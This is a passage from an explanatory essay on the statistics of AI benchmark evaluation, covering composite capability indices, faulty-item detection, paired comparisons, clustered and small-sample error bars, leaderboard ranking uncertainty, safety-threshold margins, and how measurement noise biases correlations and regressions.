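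The correlation with time horizons is limited evidence for the combined score, because any two measures that rise steadily over the years will correlate. The prediction errors on individual benchmarks are more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the curve predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers optimize for different things.

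Such patterns make the error bars too narrow, because the ECI's fit treats the remainders on different benchmarks as if they were independent and would cancel out. For example, if scores on four coding benchmarks each estimate a model's ability with an error of 1.9 points, the combined estimate would have an error of 0.95 points if the remainders were independent. If the model's coding strength makes them correlate at 0.5, the real error is 1.5 points.

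Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* directly shows this sensitivity. For maths and software, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark parameters from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in that domain alone. The cybersecurity version uses parameters from a separate fit with 34 extra cyber benchmarks, because the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

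Epoch AI gets intervals for these narrower scores by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling a model's benchmark results with replacement and refitting the capability each time. But a model needs only two benchmarks in a domain to receive a score, and two results allow only three different resamples (both results, or either one twice). If the two happen to agree, the interval will be narrow, so a narrow interval from two benchmarks is weak evidence that the score is precise.

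Even when one factor fits well, it may measure something other than what its name suggests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from a public leaderboard of open models. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor that appeared to reflect language model size (the number of parameters). Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the scores include measurement error. This model fitted better after adjusting for the number of parameters in the statistical model, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted held-out tasks more accurately than those from a method based on scaling laws (formulas that relate performance to size).

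A factor that tracks model size can still be a valid measure of capability, since larger models are generally more capable. But if the factor is only a stand-in for size, it can't explain why one model is better than another of the same size. The ECI doesn't use model size in its fit, but neither do the factor models that Kearns criticises, so leaving size out doesn't prevent this problem.

### Related models and missing scores

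Estimates of difficulty and slope depend on how many different models took the test. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that running one model many times reduces the noise in that model's results but doesn't add another test-taker. Human exams often have thousands of candidates, while an AI benchmark may have tens or hundreds of models, many of them closely related. The standard errors for items assume that the models are independent, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that related models can violate this assumption.

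If 100 models belong to ten families of ten, and deviations from the fitted curve correlate at 0.5 between models in the same family, the 100 models carry only as much information as about 18 independent ones, since $100/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 18$. Standard errors for difficulty would then be more than twice as large as the usual formula gives.

Most models fail new benchmarks, so almost all of the results on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A model that does well on one of them would then get too much credit.

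A latent-variable model can handle missing scores, but only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model did. Developers break this condition when they publish only flattering results. Suppose a developer runs eight benchmarks, each of which estimates the model's ability with a standard error of 1.9 ECI points, and publishes the four that came out best relative to expectations. The top four of eight random draws average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is about 1.4 points too high. The standard error calculated from the four published scores is 0.95 points, which does not account for this bias.

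Epoch AI limits the effect of selective publication by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, and it includes these results whatever the outcome. This does not correct for training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this training, in which case the index understates the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

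### Finding faulty items

Wrong answer keys cause an error that grows with a model's ability. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items have the wrong key, and a model gets credit for 99% of the correctly keyed items but none of the others. Its score is 96%. On a curve with a slope of 0.21 and a maximum of 100%, that is nearly 7 ECI points below a score of 99%. For a model that gets half of the correctly keyed items right, the same errors lower the estimate by less than one point.

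Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used IRT to find such items. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, and excluded near-duplicate models by requiring every pair's pattern of right and wrong answers to correlate below 0.8. Their curve has four parameters:

$$P(\theta) = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

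The floor, $c$, allows for guessing, and the ceiling, $d$, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. Each item's curve was estimated twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with it fixed at 0, so that they match it less often. If the zero-ceiling curve fits the models' answers better, the key may be wrong.

This test flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled once debatable ones were excluded. Many errors came from earlier datasets that benchmark builders had copied without checking.

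The precision figures may be somewhat too high. The test looks for items where strong models disagree with the answer key, and GPT-5.4 determined which items were mislabelled using the judgments of several strong models. A mistake that strong models share would therefore lead the test to flag a good item and GPT-5.4 to confirm the flag. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found recurring causes for the errors, but a maintainer should still treat a flag as a reason to check an item rather than delete it.

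Faulty items can also help identify models whose scores are suspect. On items flagged as mislabelled, the choices of Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate other models' answers, matched the wrong key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it to this type of benchmark. The answers alone are not enough to tell which happened, but in either case its high score overstates its ability.

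### Adaptive testing

Since an item is most informative when the model has about an even chance of getting it right, an evaluator can use fewer items by choosing them to suit each model. Li, Tang and colleagues built a system called ATLAS that does this, described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026). They estimated each item's parameters from the results of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS starts a new model with an item of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones remaining. After at least 30 items, it stops when the standard error is small enough or when it reaches 500 items.

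On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ATLAS used an average of 41 items out of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole item bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. The information formula makes such a large reduction plausible, because an item with a discrimination of 2 supplies 1 unit of information about a model with a 50% chance of success, but only 0.12 about a model with a 97% chance. At those rates, it would take about 350 of the easy items to supply as much information as 41 of the harder ones.

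Li and colleagues also found that the curves fit acceptably or well on all five benchmarks they studied. Earlier attempts to shorten benchmarks with IRT had not reported fit. However, their accuracy figures compare ATLAS with longer tests scored by the same IRT model, so they show only that the short test reproduces the long one, not that either measures the right thing. The reported standard error is also a little too small, because choosing items that appear highly discriminating tends to select those whose discrimination the calibration overestimated by chance.

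Adaptive testing doesn't help with a saturated benchmark, because when every item is easy for a model, none of them is informative. It also doesn't reduce errors that affect all items together, such as those from a prompt template or a judge. And because two models may answer different items, errors in the items' estimated difficulties don't cancel when an evaluator compares the models, as they would if both had taken the same test.

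## When is a difference between two scores more than noise?

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 73% on the same 500 questions. Whether B's lead could be luck depends on the standard error of the difference:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

The two models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so their results on individual questions are correlated. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the correlation $r$ is 0.6, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 if the models had answered different questions and $r$ were zero. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 3.5 points with the same questions and 5.6 with different ones, so a lead of 3 points could be chance in either case.

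Pairing means comparing the models question by question. In this example, they disagree on about 81 questions. B alone is right on 48 and A alone on 33. The other 419 don't help decide which model is better, and pairing removes the noise they would otherwise add.

Much of the current advice on error bars for AI evaluations goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends paired comparisons whenever two models are tested on the same questions. Anthropic's summary of that paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. In the example, the standard error would be 2.4 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.6 points at 0.7. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the results on each question, or at least their correlation. A reader who has only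 two published totals must use the larger, unpaired standard error.

### Related questions

The usual standard error treats every question as an independent draw. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists already used:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ic} - \bar s)(s_{jc} - \bar s)$$

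Here $s_{ic}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and $n$ is the number of questions. The sum covers every pair of questions within a cluster. If a model that does well on one question about a passage usually does well on the others, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two models, the evaluator replaces each score with the difference between the two models' scores on that question.

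Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave 0.44. The clustered error is 3.05 times as large, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

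When all clusters have $m$ questions and results within a cluster correlate at $\rho$, the correction multiplies the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. Qiu (2026) tested this rule in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

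Clustering the errors helped, but when Qiu resampled whole templates, the resampling counterpart of Miller's formula, the intervals still reached only 85% coverage with ten templates, because ten clusters are too few to estimate how much clusters differ. Estimating $\rho$ from a pilot on other questions and widening the usual intervals by the factor above brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for tests with 50 templates or fewer. An evaluator with only a handful of sources should therefore estimate $\rho$ from earlier results rather than from the test itself.

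### Small benchmarks

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that specialised benchmarks often have too few questions for this approximation to be reliable. If a model gets all 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero and its interval is a single point. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

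Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to check how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets of each size for each accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

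For a single model, they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score $\hat p$, where the standard error is the one that the true accuracy would imply:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The other replacement, a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, gives nearly the same result here. For paired comparisons and clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods had the right coverage on small tests. Those methods had an advantage in the main simulations because the data came from the distributions they assume. When the researchers changed the distribution of true accuracies,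 the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

This disagreement with Miller is fairly narrow, because Miller's formulas explicitly assume many questions. A fall from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with the 51% that Qiu found when problems shared templates. For a test of a few hundred questions, checking whether the questions are independent is usually more urgent than replacing the interval. With 20 questions, or a score close to 0 or 100%, the Wilson interval is clearly better and just as easy to compute.

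### The smallest detectable difference

A test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The power of a comparison is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. If B is truly 3 points better than A, the paired comparison on 500 questions has a power of 38%. Any statistically significant lead it finds for B will overstate the true difference, because an observed lead must be at least 3.5 points to count as significant.

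For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to allow for bad luck. The smallest detectable difference in the example is therefore 5.1 points with pairing and 8.0 without. Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

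Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The other two terms are the run-to-run variances of A and B, each divided by the number of times that model answers each question. In the example, detecting a true lead of 3 points would take about 1,420 questions if each model answered each question once. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of questions needed.

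Extra runs can help a lot on a short test. In Miller's 198-question illustration, increasing the runs per question from one to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, because that can turn run-to-run noise into data noise, as it did on CRUXEval. If a model's chances of success on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero makes each chance roughly 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

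Published improvements are often smaller than the relevant benchmark can detect. Anand estimated that, on benchmarks scored by AI judges, a difference had to exceed a threshold of 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 5 to be significant. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. Like Messing's intervals, Anand's thresholds are too strict for someone who cares only about particular judges' verdicts. But they are only 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference equal to the threshold would be significant only half the time.

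### Reliable scores with an unreliable difference

Sometimes the difference is itself the score of interest. A researcher might measure how much each model depends on memorised answers by subtracting its score on newly written questions from its score on public ones. If both scores have the same variance across models, reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ and a correlation of $r_{XY}$, the reliability of the difference is

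$$\rho_D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_X + \rho_Y) - r_{XY}}{1 - r_{XY}}$$

Suppose two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Each score has a variance of 100, of which 10 is error. The variance of the difference is $100 + 100 - 2 \times 80 = 40$. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 20. That leaves 20 of true variance, and the reliability of the difference is $20/40 = 0.5$. It is lower than 0.9 because subtraction removes the ability that both tests measure but keeps the noise from both. If the scores correlated at 0.9, the variance of the difference would be 20, all of it error.

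One model's gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5 points, so even a gap of 8 points is within the 95% margin of error. The average gap over twenty models has a standard error of $\sqrt{40/20}$, or 1.4 points. The researcher could therefore show that models as a group do better on public questions, but not which models memorised the most. Similarly, if companies mostly keep their order between two editions of a safety index, a company's rise is less reliable than either of its grades.

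### How certain is a rank?

A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models are equally good, there is a 63% chance that at least one pair will differ significantly at the 5% level. Holm's correction keeps that chance below 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a difference at least this large if the models were equal) and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The first step requires a difference of more than about 3.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96. The correction works only if the analyst includes every comparison they might have highlighted, not just the ones in the final text.

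These tests also give a confidence interval for a model's rank. If two of the ten models are significantly better than a model and four are significantly worse, its interval runs from 3 to 6. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, distinguish marginal intervals, which each have a 95% chance of containing one model's true rank, from simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all containing the true ranks. Marginal intervals are enough for a buyer interested in one model, but claims about the whole table require simultaneous intervals, which are wider.

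Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models that had answered MMLU questions in 57 subjects under 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every combination of question and prompt as an independent observation, the ranking had almost no uncertainty. When they instead treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the intervals widened, and any of three models could have been fourth. Claims about generalized accuracy require the second analysis. Because even a trivial difference is statistically significant on a huge benchmark, they also suggest testing whether one model leads by more than an indifference margin of, say, 2 points.

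### Why the top score is too high

The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually there partly through luck. If ten models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be $1.54 \times 1.5$, or 2.3 points, above that model's true score, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws. Each score is unbiased on its own, but selecting the highest introduces a bias. When all the models take the same questions, they share part of the error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one ranks first. If the correlation between models' errors is 0.6, the bias falls to $2.3 \times \sqrt{0.4}$, or 1.5 points.

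Real models are not equally good, so the bias has to be estimated from data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew about 270 of the 500 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the 173 models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 samples and scaled it down to fit a 500-task test. They used samples smaller than the benchmark because the gaps between nearly equal models are partly luck, and full-sized samples would treat too much of that luck as real differences between models.

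The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. Each could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the test could not separate the 13 models in the top tier. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by picking winners on one half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average bias of the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It improves any single leader's score much less. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21 but the typical size of the error only from 1.97 to 1.55, because it can't distinguish lucky winners from the others.

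In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead is larger than that. The warning is reasonable, but the previous record was also a top score and therefore also too high, so the two biases partly cancel. A paired comparison of the new leader with the old one would test progress more directly.

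### Hidden entries and fragile rankings

Readers of a public leaderboard can count the models listed, but not the variants tested privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented private testing on Chatbot Arena, including 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Readers who see only one of those variants cannot correct its score for the luck of being picked from 27. Some of the winning variant's advantage may be real, since variants differ in quality. Rating it again on fresh votes would remove the advantage that came from lucky selection and keep the real part.

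Singh and colleagues also describe an advantage that fresh votes would not remove, which is greater access to the Arena's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their own experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main recommendation is that the Arena publish every score with no option to withdraw it, which would let readers see how much selection had taken place.

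*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that deleting a handful of votes can also change the top of a ranking. It calls a leaderboard top-$k$ robust at level $\alpha$ if removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the votes can never change which models are in the top $k$. Because testing every subset of votes is infeasible, the method approximates which votes matter most for a close pair, deletes them and recomputes the ranking.

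This kind of fragility differs from sampling noise because it depends on the worst possible deletion of votes instead of a random one. Suppose one model beats another in 501,000 of a million direct votes. The lead is statistically significant at 2.0 standard errors, but deleting 2,001 of the winner's votes, or 0.2% of the total, would reverse it. That matters if someone could have planted 0.2% of the votes. If the votes are honest and independent, the standard error is the better guide.

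### Scores near a safety threshold

A safety rule often compares one score with a fixed line. Suppose a model may be released only if it violates a safety standard on fewer than 5% of prompts, and the evaluator tests it on 500. If the score has a standard error of $\mathrm{SE}$ and the true rate $T$ lies at a distance $|T - c|$ from the threshold $c$, the chance of a wrong classification is roughly

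$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|T-c|}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 50% at the line, 16% at one standard error away and 2% at two. More prompts reduce the standard error and so narrow the zone of doubt, but a model exactly on the line remains a coin toss.

The evaluator can add a margin to the pass threshold so that fewer bad models pass, though more good ones will fail. To keep the chance of passing a model with a true violation rate of 5% or more below one in twenty, the evaluator should allow at most 16 violations in 500 prompts (3.2%) instead of 25. The table shows the chance of passing under three rules.

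| True violation rate | 500 prompts, at most 25 violations | 500 prompts, at most 16 | 5,000 prompts, at most 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 67% | over 99% |
| 4% | 89% | 22% | 96% |
| 5% | 55% | 3% | 5% |
| 6% | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |

With 500 prompts, the margin stops most unsafe models but also blocks a model with an acceptable true rate of 4% in 78% of attempts. With 5,000 prompts, a margin of half a point gives the same protection, and that model nearly always passes. A developer who expects to be close to the threshold therefore has a reason to pay for a longer test.

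The right margin depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the evaluator should approve a model only when the probability that it is unsafe is below $1/(1+19)$, or 5%. With no other information about the model, this means a margin of about 1.6 standard errors. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the margin is 2.3 standard errors.

Retesting undermines any such rule, because it lets a developer select the luckiest result. Without a margin, a model with a true violation rate of 6% passes 20% of the time, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh prompts. The evaluator can prevent this by pooling the results of all attempts. The margin covers only the errors included in the standard error. If one AI judge graded every answer and missed a third of the violations, a model with a true rate of 6% would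 appear to have a rate of 4%, however many prompts the evaluator used.

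## How does noise in scores bias correlations and regressions?

Researchers often use the scores of many models as variables, for example to ask whether more capable models are safer or how fast capability has grown since 2023. Some of these scores will be too high and others too low. Such errors cancel in an average, but not in a slope or a correlation. Noise can shrink a real relationship or make one appear where none exists, depending on which score contains it.

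### How noise flattens a slope

Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on a model's true score through $Y = a + bT + u$, where $u$ is everything else that affects the outcome. The researcher doesn't know $T$ and uses the observed score $X = T + E$ instead. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. The error $E$ is unrelated to $T$ and $u$, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

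$$\hat b \;\to\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)} = \rho\, b$$

The estimated slope tends to the true slope times the reliability of the score. If the true slope is 1, the true-score variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.25, the reliability is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, so the estimated slope tends to 0.8. This shrinking towards zero is called attenuation.

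Noise in the scores flattens the regression slope because the models with the highest observed scores have, on average, scores inflated by noise. If the outcome rises one unit for each unit of true score, a model that scores 2 units above the mean but has a true score only about 1.6 units above it will have an outcome about 1.6 units higher. The estimated slope is then about 0.8 instead of 1.

Adding more models narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. If $u$ has a variance of 0.25, the standard error of the slope is about $0.6/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ models. With 25 models, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.04, which includes the true slope of 1. With 400 models, it runs from 0.74 to 0.86, which excludes it.

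A more flexible statistical model has the same problem. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) shows this for the kind of data astronomers use. Ting trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 points from the line $y = 2x$, after adding noise to $x$. When the noise was as large as the spread of $x$, the network's predictions covered only half the true range, as the formula implies. When the noise was a third as large, they covered 90% of it.

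Attenuation depends on which models take the test, because reliability does. With the test from the first section, a true slope of 1 would be estimated at about 0.84 across the twenty varied models but only 0.36 among models near the top of the market. The lower estimate would arise because the test is worse at telling the top models apart, and would not be evidence that capability matters less among them.

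Whether the flatter slope is a mistake depends on what it is used for. A buyer who wants to predict a new model's outcome from its score on the same test should use the slope of 0.8, because the new score will be as noisy as the ones used to fit that slope. A developer who wants to know how much a real one-unit gain in capability would change the outcome needs the true slope of 1.

### Correlations

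For a correlation, noise in either variable causes attenuation. The covariance again stays the same, while the noise inflates both standard deviations:

$$r_{XY} = r_{T}\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here $r_T$ is the correlation between the true scores. If it is 0.6 and the two reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.45. The formula is exact for the ordinary correlation in a large sample, and a good approximation for Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models.

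Attenuation is most harmful when researchers use a cut-off to classify results. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, simulated three chemicals in a cell and counted a pair as linked if their correlation was above 0.6. An error variance of about 15% of the biological variance was enough to push real links below that cut-off.

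### Noise in the outcome

Suppose instead that the researcher measures capability perfectly but the outcome is noisy. Independent noise in $Y$ doesn't change $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ or $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, so the estimated slope is still right on average, but it is less precise. With 100 models and the numbers above, the slope has a standard error of 0.05. Adding noise with a variance of 0.75 to the outcome raises this to 0.10, which doubles the width of the confidence interval around the slope of 1.

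But the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.71, because it measures how tightly the points cluster around the line. A researcher with a precise capability score and a noisy safety score can therefore trust the slope of safety on capability more than the correlation between them. If the researcher instead regresses capability on safety, the noise is in the predictor and shrinks the slope toward zero.

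### When two scores share their errors

All of this assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the errors correlate at $r_E$, the observed correlation gains a second term:

$$r_{XY} = r_T\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y} + r_E\sqrt{(1-\rho_X)(1-\rho_Y)}$$

When the errors in two scores are correlated, their covariance adds to the covariance of the true scores. Suppose one AI judge grades models for both honesty and helpfulness, and gives some models higher marks on both because of their style. The two qualities are unrelated, both scores have a reliability of 0.6, and their errors correlate at 0.75. Error then accounts for 0.4 of the variance in each score, so the observed correlation is $0.75 \times 0.4$, or 0.3. With 100 models this correlation would be highly significant, and adding models would make it more significant. Errors that push the two scores in opposite directions can similarly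 hide a real relationship.

Composite scores can share benchmarks as well as judges. Suppose two composites each average ten benchmarks and share four of them. Even if all the benchmarks were uncorrelated with one another, the two composites would correlate at 0.4.

The formula for a combined score can also create a correlation. The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues multiplies a model's safety score by 100 minus its capability score, each raised to a power. If safety and capability are unrelated, the user weights them equally, and both factors vary by the same amount on a log scale, the combined score will correlate with capability at about −0.7. A researcher who didn't know the formula could mistake this for evidence that more capable models are less safe.

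Regressing changes in scores on first scores causes a similar problem, because the noise in the first score is also part of the change. If no model has really improved and the test has a reliability of 0.8, the slope is −0.2. Models that first scored 10 points below the mean gain 2 points on average, and those that scored 10 points above it lose 2. The weaker models seem to catch up because their low first scores were partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat on the second test.

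### Controlling for a noisy score

Many studies test whether a policy improves safety among equally capable models by including both the policy and a capability score in the regression. Noise in the capability score makes this adjustment incomplete, so the policy's estimated effect includes some of the effect of capability.

Let capability $C$ alone drive the outcome, with a slope of 1. A policy variable $P$, such as how long a developer tests its models before release, has no effect but correlates with capability at 0.6. Both have a variance of 1. The researcher measures $P$ exactly but has only a capability score $X$ with a reliability of 0.8, so its variance is 1.25. The least-squares coefficients must satisfy two equations, one for the covariance of each predictor with the outcome:

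$$1 = 1.25\,b_X + 0.6\,b_P, \qquad 0.6 = 0.6\,b_X + b_P$$

The second equation gives $b_P = 0.6\,(1 - b_X)$. The irrelevant policy would get a coefficient of zero if the capability score got its full coefficient of 1. But noise attenuates $b_X$ to 0.72, so $b_P$ comes out at 0.17. For a correlation of $r$ between policy and capability and a reliability of $\rho$, the policy's coefficient is

$$b_P = \frac{r\,(1-\rho)}{1 - r^2\rho}$$

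| Reliability of the capability score | Coefficient on capability (truth: 1) | Coefficient on the policy (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

With no control, the policy's coefficient would be 0.6. A control with a reliability of 0.8 therefore removes almost three quarters of the confounding, but the rest can still mislead. If capability lowers safety instead of raising it, the policy's coefficient is negative, and a harmless policy appears to reduce safety.

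Larger studies are more likely to report the false effect as a finding. If capability explains half the variance in the outcome, the policy's effect is significant at the 5% level in roughly 9% of studies with 20 models and 75% of those with 400.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use a simulated example to show that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a false effect. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so ice cream sales and drownings correlate. They simulated 120 days and controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. The correlation between sales and drownings was still 0.33, compared with −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature instead. Over 10,000 simulations, controlling for the ratings left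 a statistically significant false effect 92% of the time.

They also found that false positives are most common at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Controlling for a score that is almost pure noise removes hardly any confounding, but their simulations gave all predictors the same reliability, so the predictor being tested was also very noisy and unlikely to be significant at all. If the researcher knows the policy variable exactly, as with a release date, noise in that variable can't hide the false effect, which keeps growing as the capability score becomes less reliable.

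### Do safety scores merely track capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how many safety benchmarks really measure general capability. If a benchmark does, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, hence the title. They scored 26 chat models on capability using the first principal component of twelve benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance (71% here). They then reversed safety scales where needed so that higher meant safer, and calculated the capability score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

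| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Science questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
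| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral or factual knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while tests of model behavior may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation each time.

Independent noise lowers correlations, so it can't explain the high ones. If ETHICS and the capability score each had a reliability of 0.9, the correlation between their true scores would be 0.91. Low correlations are harder to interpret, because the benchmark may measure something other than capability or its scores may be noisy. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.5 whose true scores correlate with capability at 0.55 would show a correlation of 0.39,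 and would pass as distinct from capability because it has too few items. They say that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, but readers need the benchmark's reliability to tell the two cases apart.

The high correlations also owe something to the choice of models, which ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. With a spread that wide, almost any test that requires understanding the question will correlate with capability. If a correlation is $r$ in one group, and another group has only a fraction $k$ of its spread in capability, the correlation there is

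$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

provided the slope and the scatter around it are the same. A correlation of 0.82 would fall to 0.43 among models with a third of the spread. So a benchmark might mostly measure capability across all 26 models and still say something separate about the handful that a buyer is choosing between.

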